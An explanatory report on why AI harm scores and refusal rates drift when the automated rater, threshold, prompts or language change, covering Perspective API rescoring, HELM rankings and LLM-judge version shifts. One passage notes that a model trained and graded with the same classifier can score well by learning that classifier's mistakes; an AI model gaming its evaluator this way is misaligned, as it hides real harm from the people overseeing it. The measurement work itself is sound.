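# Keeping AI harm scores comparable over time when the automated rater and the language change

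## What an automated harm score measures and why its trend can mislead

An automated harm score is a number or verdict that a program assigns to a piece of text to indicate how toxic, abusive or dangerous it is. The program, called a harm rater, is either a trained classifier or a language model working from a rubric. Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these scores to estimate how often their models produce harmful output. They automate the scoring because a single evaluation can include thousands of responses in several languages, more than people can read for every release.

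The result is usually published as a percentage, and readers compare it with the percentage for last year's model. The comparison is sound only if the same measurement produced both numbers, and often it did not. Developers retrain, replace, and sometimes withdraw their raters. Abusive vocabulary and people's views of what counts as abuse also change. A falling percentage may therefore come from a safer model, a more lenient rater, or a rater that misses newer forms of abuse.

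### From prompts to a chart

In June, Anthropic (2026) published a system card (the document of test results that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos 5 and a more heavily safeguarded version, Claude Fable 5. One of its tests shows every step in producing an automated harm score. Anthropic took 61 prompts that violate its usage policy, including requests for malware and for software to monitor people without their consent, and gave each one to Mythos 5 ten times, producing 610 outputs. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded them. Anthropic reported that 90.25% of the outputs counted as refusals and listed this share in a table with those of three earlier models.

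That figure means that 9.75% of the outputs did not count as refusals. This is a flag rate, the share of texts that a harm rater scores above a chosen threshold. Developers often publish the complement under a name such as "harmless response rate", where higher is better, so it helps to check whether higher values on a chart are better or worse. Plotting the flag rates of successive models against their release dates produces the familiar trend line of AI becoming safer, or less safe, over the years.

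A classifier typically returns a score between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as harmful. This choice is easy to overlook. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 241 papers that used or studied Google's Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, and describes ad hoc thresholds such as 0.7 that researchers often left unreported. A score of 0.7 is hard to interpret because it does not correspond to the severity of the text, to how common such text is, or to the share of annotators who would call it toxic. A language model that returns a plain yes or no also applies a threshold, set by the wording of its instructions.

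The two kinds of rater also get their definitions of harm from different sources. A classifier learns its definition from examples that people have labelled, so the definition can shift when the developer retrains it. A language-model judge reads a written policy or rubric each time it scores a text. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, for example, recommends a family of open models for classifying content against a policy that the user provides. Redefining harm for such a rater only requires editing a paragraph, which is convenient but makes changes easy to lose track of. Hartmann and colleagues point out that whoever writes the prompt chooses the definition, and that people track versions of prompts no more carefully than they tracked versions of classifiers.

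Harm is too broad and contested for either kind of rater to measure directly. A measurement needs a construct, which is a narrower, explicitly defined property, such as toxicity, that the score should capture. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) discuss attack success rates, which record how often testers manage to make a model misbehave. They distinguish the judge, which issues the verdicts, from an ideal criterion, which for a company policy would be an expert's ruling on whether the response breaks it. Testers have only the judge's verdicts, but they want to draw conclusions about the criterion. The researchers also note that a precise definition can be useless for assessing safety, as it would be if misbehaviour were defined as any response containing the word "hibiscus".

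Real tests fail in less obvious ways. The same team examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from a published set. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one prompt, while seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. A high flag rate on those ten prompts mostly shows that a model answers political questions.

A reader of the chart wants to know the true rate, which is the share of texts that a stated group of people would judge harmful under a stated definition. A different group or definition may give a different rate. When harm is a matter of degree, researchers refer to a text's latent harm level, the unobserved degree of harm that a measurement model estimates from the text's scores.

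### What can change between two points

The model, the prompts, the rater, the threshold, the language and the human standard can each differ between one point on the chart and the next. Readers usually want to know about changes in the model.

The system being scored can also change while the model's name stays the same. In the June card, Claude Fable 5 gave harmless responses to 98.51% of harmful requests on Anthropic's consumer site. The later card for Claude Fable 5.1 lists Fable 5 at 99.54%. The failure rate had dropped by more than two thirds, from 1.49% to 0.46%, while the figure for the bare model, without the site's standing instructions, stayed at 96.94%. The later card mentions only "routine evaluation updates". If Anthropic revised the site's instructions, the product became safer, but if it changed the evaluation instead, the product may be no safer than before.

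Developers change test prompts for good reasons. With GPT-5, OpenAI announced that it would soon stop publishing an older test set, because results had bunched near the top and no longer showed small improvements, and it moved to a harder set. Anthropic refreshed its violence prompts for the June card, with less weight on rhetoric and more on planning and logistics. But a fixed set of prompts can also mislead, because the way it was built can favour newer models. One jailbreak test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) used prompts that attacker models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI expected those earlier models to do worse, so some of Astra's lead on that test may reflect the choice of prompts.

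The rater can also change. In its June card, Anthropic switched the grader for its malicious-coding test from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 and warned that results might look slightly different. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 95.24% of the malicious requests in that card, five points more than Mythos 5. The subsequent card, for Claude Opus 5, describes the test in the same terms, again with 61 prompts and ten runs, but puts Opus 4.8 at 89.42%, slightly behind Mythos 5. The flag rate for Opus 4.8 had more than doubled. Anthropic cites "evaluation updates" without itemising them. The figures for Mythos 5 are identical in both cards, so a new grader for every model is probably not the explanation. Anthropic may have re-run Opus 4.8 and carried over the Mythos 5 figures, but an outsider cannot tell.

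Research on language-model judges mostly concerns general judging tasks, not harm, but it confirms that changing the rater can change a score even when the responses stay the same. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) stress this point in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. They compared judge upgrades on four datasets and found no robust gain between neighbouring releases of one commercial model series.

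Changing the scale or threshold can have the same effect, even with the same rater. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) kept one judge, GPT-5-mini, and changed only the range of numbers it could award. After conversion to a common 0–100 scale, average scores on a benchmark of open-ended questions fell by up to 9.8 points, while the ranking of the eight models tested stayed the same. The experiment measured answer quality, but a similar shift in harm scores would change the flag rate if the cut-off stayed fixed.

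Language drift is change over time in vocabulary, word meaning or norms that alters how harmful a given text is or how well a rater detects it. Slurs evolve, and people invent coded terms to get past filters. Keeping the rater unchanged does not solve this problem, because an old classifier will keep scoring a phrase as harmless after it has become a coded insult.

The human standard for harm also changes. For a new set of influence-operation tests, Anthropic adopted criteria that count partial help toward a harmful outcome as harmful, even if the response doesn't complete the request. A conversation that passed under a looser rule can fail under this one. Category names don't reliably show such changes. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI merged "hate" and "harassment" into a single evaluation, and renamed its "violence" evaluation "gore" without changing it.

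In the Astra card, OpenAI advises readers generally not to compare its latest results with scores from earlier cards, because policies, graders and datasets change. The company instead reports scores for a few older models beside the new one. This helps readers compare neighbouring releases, but the scores in a chart covering several years would still lack a common basis for comparison.

### How a flag rate can halve when nothing becomes safer

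A short identity connects the flag rate to the true rate:

q = p·s + (1 − p)·f

Here q is the flag rate and p is the true rate. The rater's sensitivity, s, is the share of harmful texts it flags, and its false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless texts it flags. The first term is the share of all texts that are harmful and flagged, and the second is the share that are harmless but flagged. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this as the classical misclassification relationship, and Chouldechova and colleagues derive the same expression for attack success rates.

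Suppose a model's true rate of harmful outputs is 2% in each of two years, and its developer replaces the rater in between. The results for 10,000 outputs, 200 of them harmful, are as follows.

| | Old rater | New rater |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (s) | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| False-positive rate (f) | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Harmful outputs flagged, of 200 | 160 | 140 |
| Harmless outputs flagged, of 9,800 | 294 | 98 |
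| Flag rate (q) | 4.54% | 2.38% |

The flag rate nearly halves although nothing became safer. Of the 216 lost flags, 196 are false alarms that the new rater avoids. The developer may have had good reason to switch, since the new rater makes 158 mistakes compared with the old one's 334, but it also misses 60 harmful outputs, up from 40. Raising the threshold on an unchanged classifier produces the same pattern, lowering both s and f.

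The same switch can also hide a real increase in harm. If the true rate doubled to 4% when the new rater was introduced, the flag rate would still fall from 4.54% to 3.76%. The true rate would have to exceed about 5.1% for the flag rate to rise.

The identity is equivalent to q = f + p·(s − f). When harm is rare, the second term is small and false positives can dominate the score, which matters for estimates of ordinary use. OpenAI forecast in the GPT-5.6 card that its automated labelling would mark about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns as violating its harassment policy. A rise in the false-positive rate of nine per 100,000, far too small to notice in a normal accuracy test, would roughly double that figure. OpenAI cautions that the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. On difficult test sets, where failures are common, sensitivity has a larger effect on the score.

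Even if the rater stays the same, its sensitivity s and false-positive rate f can change, because they also depend on the texts being rated. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both misbehave half the time and one judge that is 80% accurate on each. One system scores 0.46 and the other 0.60, because the judge makes a different mix of errors on each. (Those scores imply s = 0.76 and f = 0.16 for the first system, and s = 0.90 and f = 0.30 for the second.) They also cite a case in which two judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harmful behaviour, an error that was rare with other models. A new model with a new style of refusing could therefore change the flag rate even if it were no more or less harmful than the old one.

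Even a flag rate of zero is only limited evidence that the true rate is low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that caught roughly a fifth of the defects in the work of transaction agents, a setting quite different from toxicity. In one part of the study the judge reported no defects, and that result could not put an upper limit on the true rate. The identity can be solved to estimate p, but only with human labels from which to estimate s and f.

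### The parallel with examinations

Exam results have the same problem. A higher pass rate may mean that pupils learned more, but the candidates, questions and examiners can all change from year to year. In a harm evaluation, the model is the candidate, the prompts are the questions and the outputs are the answers. The rater is the examiner, the policy or rubric is the mark scheme, and the threshold is the pass mark. Language drift is like a word in a vocabulary question falling out of everyday use. A change in the human standard is like an exam board revising what it counts as good prose.

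Unlike exam candidates, AI models sometimes grade their own work. In one capability test in the Fable 5.1 card, each model tested also judges whether it broke into a program through the intended flaw. The judge therefore changes whenever the model does, and the published scores alone cannot show how much of a difference comes from each role.

Testing specialists have terms for these problems that apply well here. Rater severity is a rater's systematic tendency to score the same texts as more harmful than another rater does; the old rater in the worked example was the more severe. Rater drift is change over time in how a rater, or its successor under the same name, scores identical texts. An anchor set is a fixed collection of texts, usually with human labels, that evaluators score repeatedly to detect or correct drift. Rescoring means having the current rater score texts that an earlier rater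 scored. Linking is any method of relating scores from one instrument to the scale of another, and equating is its strictest form, after which the two sets of scores are interchangeable. The goal is measurement invariance, which means that texts with the same latent harm level have the same distribution of scores in every group or period.

The simplest difference between raters is severity, where one is consistently harsher than another, but it may not be the most common. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) argues that replacing a language-model judge changes the whole instrument, so that some items swap places in the ranking and no uniform adjustment can restore their order. Similarly, adding five marks to every exam script cannot reconcile two examiners who disagree about which script is better. The paper's argument is about language-model judges in general, and extending it to harm raters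 is an inference.

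## How retraining one classifier changed published toxicity results

The best-documented case of rater drift in harm measurement involves Google's Perspective API. Google's Jigsaw unit launched the free service in 2017 to help news sites and forums moderate comments. Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering for the tool, told Tech Brew (2023) that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had since used it to evaluate their AI models' output and to remove harmful text from training data.

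Jigsaw kept retraining the classifier behind Perspective API. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) dates one numbered release, TOXICITY@6, to August 2018. But by 2023, users could not call an earlier version, and Jigsaw had warned them that scores might change without notice.

### What a score of 0.7 meant

In *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, Jigsaw counts a comment as toxic if it is so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would probably drive someone out of a discussion. Jigsaw had at least ten crowd workers rate each training comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the surrounding conversation. It described the classifier's score as the likelihood that a reader would perceive a comment as toxic. Rieder and Skop point out that a comment scoring 0.9 is therefore not necessarily more severe than one scoring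 0.6.

The number was not a plain probability either. Jigsaw normalised its scores against a reference set in which half the comments were toxic and half were not, according to documentation that Hartmann and colleagues cite. Few real collections of text look like that. If a score x is an accurate probability for the balanced set, Bayes' rule converts it into a probability for a collection in which a share p of the texts is toxic:

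P = x·p / (x·p + (1 − x)(1 − p))

A score of 0.7 then means a 70% chance of toxicity when half the texts are toxic, about 21% when one in ten is, and under 5% when one in fifty is. At a score of 0.5 the formula reduces to p, so a comment sitting exactly on that threshold is no more likely to be toxic than one drawn at random from the same source. (The conversion assumes that toxic comments in the two collections resemble each other, and likewise harmless ones, which is generous.)

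A check on real data gave a similar result. In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) took 1,000 tweets sent to candidates in the UK's 2017 general election, spread evenly across the range of Perspective scores, and had five trained annotators label them using Jigsaw's definition. A score of about 0.7 corresponded to a probability of only about 0.2 that a tweet was toxic. The balanced reference set may not explain the whole gap, because the annotators differed greatly, with one calling 12 of the tweets toxic and another 103. Counts also depended heavily on the threshold. One candidate received ten tweets scoring above 0.7 but only two above 0.8.

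Vidgen and colleagues understood the normalisation mainly as a way to keep a score of 0.8 useful as a cut-off for moderators while Jigsaw updated the model. It could do this only on average, and only for text resembling the reference set. A new version could still score a particular sentence very differently from the old one, and researchers applied other thresholds, such as 0.5 and 0.7, to other kinds of text.

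### The same sentences in 2020 and 2023

Perspective scores entered language model research largely through RealToxicityPrompts, a test set that Samuel Gehman and colleagues released in 2020. They used Perspective to pick about 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of the score range. They then split each sentence into a prompt and a continuation and scored the halves separately with Perspective. To test a model, researchers collect 25 of its continuations for each prompt and score those with Perspective. They report results separately for toxic prompts, those that scored above 0.5, and for the rest.

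In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues rescored the same texts with the service (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). The number of prompts rated toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper calls this a 49% net reduction, and Hartmann and colleagues repeat that figure, but the two counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way. The average prompt score fell from 0.29 to 0.19.

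The researchers also rescored the whole sentences, which Gehman and colleagues had originally divided equally among the four ranges.

| Toxicity score | Sentences in 2020 (approx.) | Sentences in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 25,000 | 5,228 |

The flag rate on these sentences fell from about 50% to 25% at a threshold of 0.5, and from about 25% to 5% at a threshold of 0.75. Two teams could have rescored the same text with the same two classifiers and reported a drop of half or of four fifths, depending only on the threshold they chose.

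Many of the largest changes look like corrected mistakes. A prompt about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02, while a prompt about "consummate bullshitters" rose from 0.10 to 0.78. But these are the most extreme cases, and Pozzobon and colleagues did not have people relabel the prompts. Their results show that the later classifier was more lenient on this dataset, but not how many of the 10,000 reversals were improvements.

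The fall probably overstates the drift on ordinary text because of how Gehman and colleagues chose their sentences. Most web text is harmless, so a search through a great deal of it for 25,000 sentences scoring above 0.75 will pick up many harmless ones that the classifier then in use overrated. A later version that made different errors would score those sentences lower even if it were just as severe on average. Rescoring cannot separate this selection effect from a general change in severity, so the 46% is a poor correction factor for any other dataset.

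### A leaderboard scored by more than one version

The Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), a benchmark that Percy Liang and colleagues launched in November 2022, shows how retraining the classifier affected toxicity results for text written by models. HELM's maintainers add new models to a shared table as they come out. For the toxicity test, each model wrote five continuations of each of 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The maintainers scored a model's output when they added the model and did not update the score afterwards, so models in the same table could have been scored by different versions of the classifier.

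In April 2023, less than six months after the launch, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs of all 37 models. On HELM's main measure, the share of outputs flagged as toxic, 13 models received a new value and 24 changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved furthest, from 35th place to 23rd, when its flag rate after toxic prompts fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 stayed at 10.1% but dropped three places because other models' rates had changed. The rate for YaLM, a Russian model, rose from 15.7% to 16.7%, so subtracting a constant from the old scores would not have reproduced the new table.

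Small changes in score could cause large changes in rank, because many of the models were within a few tenths of a percentage point of each other. The models with the lowest toxicity stayed near the top. Most of these came from Cohere, whose researchers wrote the paper. Someone choosing between a very toxic model and a fairly clean one would have made the same choice from either table, but the order of the models in the middle meant little.

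Even the rescored ranking mixed versions of Perspective, because the prompts kept their 2020 labels. When Pozzobon and colleagues relabelled the prompts as well, the results changed again, including those for text-curie-001.

| Prompt labels | Scores of continuations | Flag rate, toxic prompts | Flag rate, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | As published by HELM | 10.7% | 2.2% |
| 2020 | April 2023 | 9.0% | 1.7% |
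| April 2023 | April 2023 | 12.8% | 2.1% |

All three rows describe the same stored outputs. After toxic prompts, the model looks safer than HELM had reported if only the continuations get new scores, and less safe if the prompts do too. Relabelling the prompts raised the flag rate in both groups because it moved some prompts from the toxic group to the non-toxic group. Those prompts provoked fewer toxic continuations than the rest of the toxic group but more than the rest of the non-toxic group, so moving them raised both averages.

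HELM also followed a different procedure from the original test. It used five continuations instead of 25, counted identical toxic continuations only once, and took Perspective's score for the first section of a text rather than for the whole text. Because of these differences, Pozzobon and colleagues warn against comparing HELM's toxicity figures with those in papers that followed the original protocol, and using the same version of Perspective would not have been enough to make them comparable.

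### Papers that copied older baselines

A paper proposing a way to make models less toxic usually compares the new method with earlier ones, often using results copied from previous papers. If the rater has become more lenient in the meantime, the new method gains an advantage unrelated to its quality.

Pozzobon and colleagues found an example in UDDIA, a 2022 technique whose paper took its baseline results from a 2021 paper. The main metric was expected maximum toxicity, the highest score among 25 continuations of each prompt, averaged over all prompts. Rescoring the same outputs cut UDDIA's figure from 33.2% to 23.6% a few months after a major conference had accepted the UDDIA paper. The researchers found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain such a large change. Because this metric keeps only the highest of 25 scores, it is also unusually sensitive to changes in the rater's false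 alarm rate.

With all six methods scored by the same version of the classifier, UDDIA, the method the paper was promoting, looked worse relative to the others than it had in the published comparison. An older method called DAPT looked better, and the relative positions of the remaining four barely changed.

Pozzobon and colleagues could check these claims only because the original researchers had released their outputs or agreed to share them. They advise researchers to rescore all released outputs before comparing them with new results, and to treat earlier scores as out of date where the outputs are unavailable. Dating each score would at least let readers see which comparisons to distrust.

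### How widely researchers relied on one classifier

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that involved Perspective. Of these, 140 used the classifier to measure or filter text: 61 evaluated language models, 50 studied online discussion, and 29 filtered training data. Another 83 tested the classifier or treated it as a baseline to beat, and 18 criticised it. The review probably missed some papers, since the team found 12 of the 241 only by tracing citations from datasets. The team did not work out how many of the 140 would reach a different conclusion after rescoring.

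Their sharper criticism concerns developers who used Perspective both to filter a model's training data and to grade the finished model. If a developer deletes every training document that Perspective flags, the abuse it misses stays in the data. The filter also removes harmless text that Perspective wrongly flags, which past studies found includes a disproportionate amount of African-American English and of writing by and about LGBTQ people. The model learns from what remains, and Perspective then scores its outputs.

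In the previous section's identity, this lowers both the sensitivity s and the false-positive rate f. The remaining harmful outputs are disproportionately ones the rater misses, and the model seldom writes the harmless text that would trigger a false alarm. The flag rate can therefore fall further than the true rate even if nobody retrains the classifier. Rescoring with the same rater would repeat its errors, so detecting them requires human judges or a classifier trained on different labels.

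Researchers also used Perspective both to label training data for some detoxification methods and to score the results. Hartmann and colleagues argue that a model trained this way can score well by learning the classifier's mistakes. They acknowledge that their evidence is qualitative and comes from how researchers used the tool. Nobody has yet measured how much this effect lowered any particular model's toxicity score.

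### Why freezing the classifier would not have been better

Jigsaw had good reasons to retrain its classifier. Its slides show one early problem, in which a naively trained model gave "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" a toxicity score of 0.82 and a plain definition of a Muslim as a follower of Islam a score of 0.46. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* explains that the model had done well on its test data and that the team had already audited the human labels. Users still found the false alarms. A second audit traced them to the training set, where most comments that mentioned race, religion or gender were labeled toxic.

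The developers responded by adding harmless text from Wikipedia to the training data, so that the classifier would stop treating the name of a group as a sign of abuse. This fits what Pozzobon and colleagues later saw in RealToxicityPrompts, where "black" and "white" were among the prominent words in prompts that lost their toxic label. A frozen classifier would have kept penalising models for mentioning these groups. Its scores would have been comparable over time but partly wrong, and a developer could have improved a model's score by training it to avoid the subject of gay people.

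A frozen classifier also becomes less accurate as abusive language changes. Hartmann and colleagues accept that new slurs and coded language justified updates, but object to the secrecy. Retraining had not removed all the classifier's errors. By the time the service was handling 500 million requests a day, outside researchers had found that it recognised only 66% of hate speech containing a slur. It also misjudged more than four fifths of the comments that quoted or referred to hate speech to condemn it, as VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily* reported. Hartmann and colleagues add that its scores were uneven across languages.

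Retraining the classifier damaged research because Jigsaw did not keep the old version available. Jigsaw could have kept improving the classifier while numbering its releases and leaving the previous one running for a while, which would have let researchers score the same texts with both versions and report the difference. Pozzobon and colleagues also suggest that a benchmark such as HELM rescore a small control set whenever it adds a model, and rescore every earlier model if the control results change.

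### What survives after 31 December 2026

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as the last day of service, after which no version of the classifier will be available. It cites lower demand for a standalone tool and rules out direct help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the model versions for each language, the annotation guidelines and the remaining data on score distributions, but the announcement offers none of these. Without the model weights, nobody will be able to repeat the 2023 rescoring or check an old result with the model that produced it.

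Hartmann and colleagues have tried to preserve what they can without inside access. Between 22 May and 28 August 2026, they sent about 6.2 million texts from 77 public datasets to Perspective and obtained scores for 5,897,618 of them. Most of the failures were in languages that Perspective does not support. For each text, their archive records the time of the request, which has to stand in for a version number, and scores on six attributes, including toxicity, insult and threat. The archive leaves out the texts, partly to respect the datasets' access rules, so users must fetch them from the original sources, where some social media posts may no longer be available.

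The archive is mainly useful for connecting a successor's scores to Perspective's scale. A team can score the same texts with its new classifier, pair each score with the archived one, and estimate how the two sets relate, which is a form of linking. The archive also includes RealToxicityPrompts, which now has scores from 2020, 2023 and 2026. Researchers can compare these to check whether the drift that Pozzobon and colleagues found continued, slowed or reversed.

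The archive has no Perspective scores for new text, such as the responses of a chatbot released in 2027, and a link estimated from web comments may not hold for that text. The archive also reflects the classifier only as it was in the summer of 2026, and Jigsaw could have updated it even during those three months. A result published in 2020 came from an earlier version, so a link to the 2026 scale does not automatically apply to it. Researchers who still have old model outputs can fix this by scoring them with Perspective before the end of December and publishing the scores with the date.

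No existing classifier is a simple replacement for Perspective. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on datasets that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so its definition of toxicity is largely Jigsaw's. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen, but users can keep a fixed copy. OpenAI's free moderation service has thirteen fixed categories, but according to Hartmann and colleagues, the model behind its single "latest" label may change. Moving to it would recreate the problem Perspective's users have just had. Open-weight safety classifiers such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let users keep a fixed copy, but each user writes their own policy.

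Some users are already switching to general-purpose language models. Staff at Discourse, which makes forum software, recommend the switch to customers who relied on Perspective, citing lower costs and more flexibility. For research, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open-weight classifiers reported alongside them. They also want anyone who uses a language model to judge toxicity to disclose its settings and instructions.

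## What changes when one language model replaces another as the judge

A team that switches from Perspective to a general-purpose language model gets a rater that the provider may replace within months. When the model changes, the rubric, threshold and surrounding software usually stay the same. Unless someone records the change, scores from two different judges are stored together as one series.

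The most careful studies of replacing one judge model with another used research proposals, student essays and maths questions. They show what kinds of change to look for and how to detect them, but because none of them involved harm scoring, the sizes of the changes they report do not carry over to toxicity or safety scores. Fewer studies have replaced the judge in safety scoring, and their results are mixed.

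### Three ways a judge can change

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Guijia Zhang and Harry Yang treat a judge as a mathematical function that turns a text into a score:

s(x) = g(w·z(x) + b)

Here x is the text and z(x) is a list of assessments of it, one for each criterion. The criteria for a research proposal include soundness, evidence and novelty, while those for a harm rater might be hostility and practical danger. The weights w set how much each criterion counts toward a total, and the offset b raises or lowers every total equally. The function g converts the total into a number on the judge's scale, with higher totals giving higher scores. A new model can change any of these parts, and each change affects the scores in a different way.

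| Change | Part that moves | Observable sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | b | The average moves but texts keep their order | Calibrate: convert old scores to the new scale |
| Order | w | Some pairs of texts swap places | Rescore the old texts, or keep the old judge |
| Resolution | g becomes nearly flat | Scores pile up on one value, even though the written reasons still differ | Withhold the new judge |

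In a harm evaluation, if the new judge shifts every score by the same amount, the verdict would change only for texts near the threshold. If it ranks the texts differently, it could clear some that the old judge rated among the worst. If it distinguishes less finely between texts, the change is easy to overlook because the software still receives a valid number for each one.

### Three replacements under controlled conditions

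Zhang and Yang tested three pairs of open-weight models, one each from Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and Mistral's Mistral-Small families. Anyone can download these models, so the researchers could keep using exactly the same files. Both versions in each pair scored the same research proposals with the same rubric. The researchers had derived 348 proposals from submissions to machine-learning conferences, and human reviewers had already rated their soundness and identified flaws. They set aside 48 as anchors (12 sound, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary) and used the other 300 as a larger pool.

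The table gives the shifts, measured in standard deviations of the scores. The rank correlation is Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two judges put every pair of texts in the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated.

| Replacement | Shift on anchors | Shift on pool | Rank correlation | Tied pairs | Turnover in the top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 18% | 37% |
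| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 0.51 | 26% | 39% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 86% | 59% |

In two of the three pairs, the newer model was more lenient, although people who run these judges often expect a newer model to be stricter. Gemma's shift on the pool was small enough to be due to chance. Zhang and Yang classify the Qwen replacement as mainly a change of origin, the Gemma replacement as a change of order, and the Mistral replacement as a loss of resolution.

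The newer Mistral gave 93% of the pool proposals the same score, even though its written reasons were specific to each proposal. When asked only to list defects, it produced counts that separated sound from flawed proposals better than its predecessor's did. The failure was in converting its assessments into scores. Changing the randomness setting made no difference, but rewording the rubric without changing its meaning restored part of the spread. On a separate set of code-review tasks, the same model used its scale normally. A judge can therefore fail on one task, with one wording, while its explanations look fine in a spot check.

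Some of the reshuffling in the table is noise, because a language model may score the same text differently on a second pass. Zhang and Yang measured this noise by having every version score the pool twice. The two passes agreed at a τ of 0.68 to 0.82 for the Qwen and Gemma versions, but only 0.34 for the older Mistral. In all three families, the old and new versions agreed with each other less than either agreed with itself. Beyond the noise, replacing the old version with the new one added 12 percentage points of turnover in the top 30% for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

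A newer judge might also score differently because it knows more about the subject. To test this, the researchers gave the older and newer versions of Qwen and Gemma the same background facts. The facts barely narrowed the gap between the versions' scores, and irrelevant facts narrowed it by at least as much. The versions were responding differently to the same information.

### Why one correction can fix an average and little else

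Suppose a harm rater adds a hostility score and a danger score. A crude insult has hostility 6 and danger 0, and politely worded dangerous instructions have hostility 2 and danger 4, so both score 6. If the replacement rater weights hostility by 0.5 and danger by 1.5, the insult scores 3 and the instructions score 7.

The old judge scored both texts 6, and the new judge scores one 3 and the other 7, so the average has fallen from 6 to 5. Subtracting one point from the old scores reproduces the new average but leaves each text two points away from its new score. No formula based only on the old score could do better on both texts, because it would give them the same corrected score. The flag rate is also wrong, since at a threshold of 5.5 the new judge flags one of the two texts and the corrected scores flag neither.

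The results for the proposals were similar. For Qwen, corrections fitted to 40 or 80 proposals typically removed 76% to 81% of the average gap on the rest of the pool. But a straight-line correction removed less than 8% of the variation between individual proposals' gaps, even when fitted to the whole pool. Part of that variation was noise that no correction could have predicted. When Zhang and Yang repeated the measurement, the individual Qwen gaps correlated at only 0.25 between runs.

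Gemma provides better evidence because its gaps were repeatable, with a correlation of 0.81. The newer Gemma was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the proposals human reviewers had rated lowest, 0.20 more lenient on the middle group and 0.43 more lenient on the best. These differences nearly cancelled out, so the average shift was only 0.11.

A similar pattern in a harm rater would make comparisons between AI models unreliable. A correction fitted to the outputs of a model that is often rude but rarely dangerous would not suit a model with the opposite faults, even if the correction reproduced the first model's flag rate exactly.

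### A 200-call check before switching

Zhang and Yang propose an audit that takes about 200 calls to the judges. The evaluator prepares a small anchor set from the same kind of text the judge will score, including items known to be good and items known to be bad, and has both versions score it more than once. The evaluator then asks three questions in a fixed order:

1. Has the new judge stopped distinguishing texts? If more than half its scores are the same, or if it barely separates the good anchors from the bad ones, it should not go into use.
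2. Has the order changed by more than noise? If the two versions agree with each other less than each agrees with itself, the evaluator should rescore the old texts or keep the old judge.
3. Do more than 10% of the anchors move across the pass mark? If so, the evaluator should calibrate.

The order matters because a judge that gives everything a 6 may have a perfectly respectable average.

The researchers chose the thresholds after seeing much of their data, then tried them unchanged on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, in versions dated seven weeks apart. On the anchors, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter and changed the accept-or-reject decision on 12.5% of proposals. Under the audit's thresholds, these differences called for calibration. When both models scored 220 proposals from the pool, GPT-5.5 was 0.73 standard deviations stricter and a third of the decisions changed.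 The audit result was therefore right about the direction and kind of problem but badly underestimated its size. Calibration on the anchors reduced the share of changed decisions in the pool to 19%.

The order check is hard to apply. Taken literally, it would also have flagged the Qwen and GPT replacements, because each version agreed with the other less than with itself. Yet Zhang and Yang recommend calibration for both. Real replacements seem to mix the types of change. Calibration may be enough for a claim about an average, but a claim about particular texts or rankings needs rescoring.

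About 24 well-chosen anchors gave the same diagnosis as the full set when the judge was healthy. The anchors have to come from the task being scored. Qwen shifted toward leniency on proposals but barely did on code review, so finding no shift in a judge's scores for essays or general helpfulness would be weak evidence that it still scores threats the same way.

### Twelve judges marking the same essays

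Examination boards have long checked whether their markers are equally strict. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, applied the same checks to twelve language models from four providers. The study used 2,377 essays, of which 977 were Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, marked from 0 to 1,000, and 1,400 were English school essays. Each model scored the essays three times, except that one model became unavailable before the English part began.

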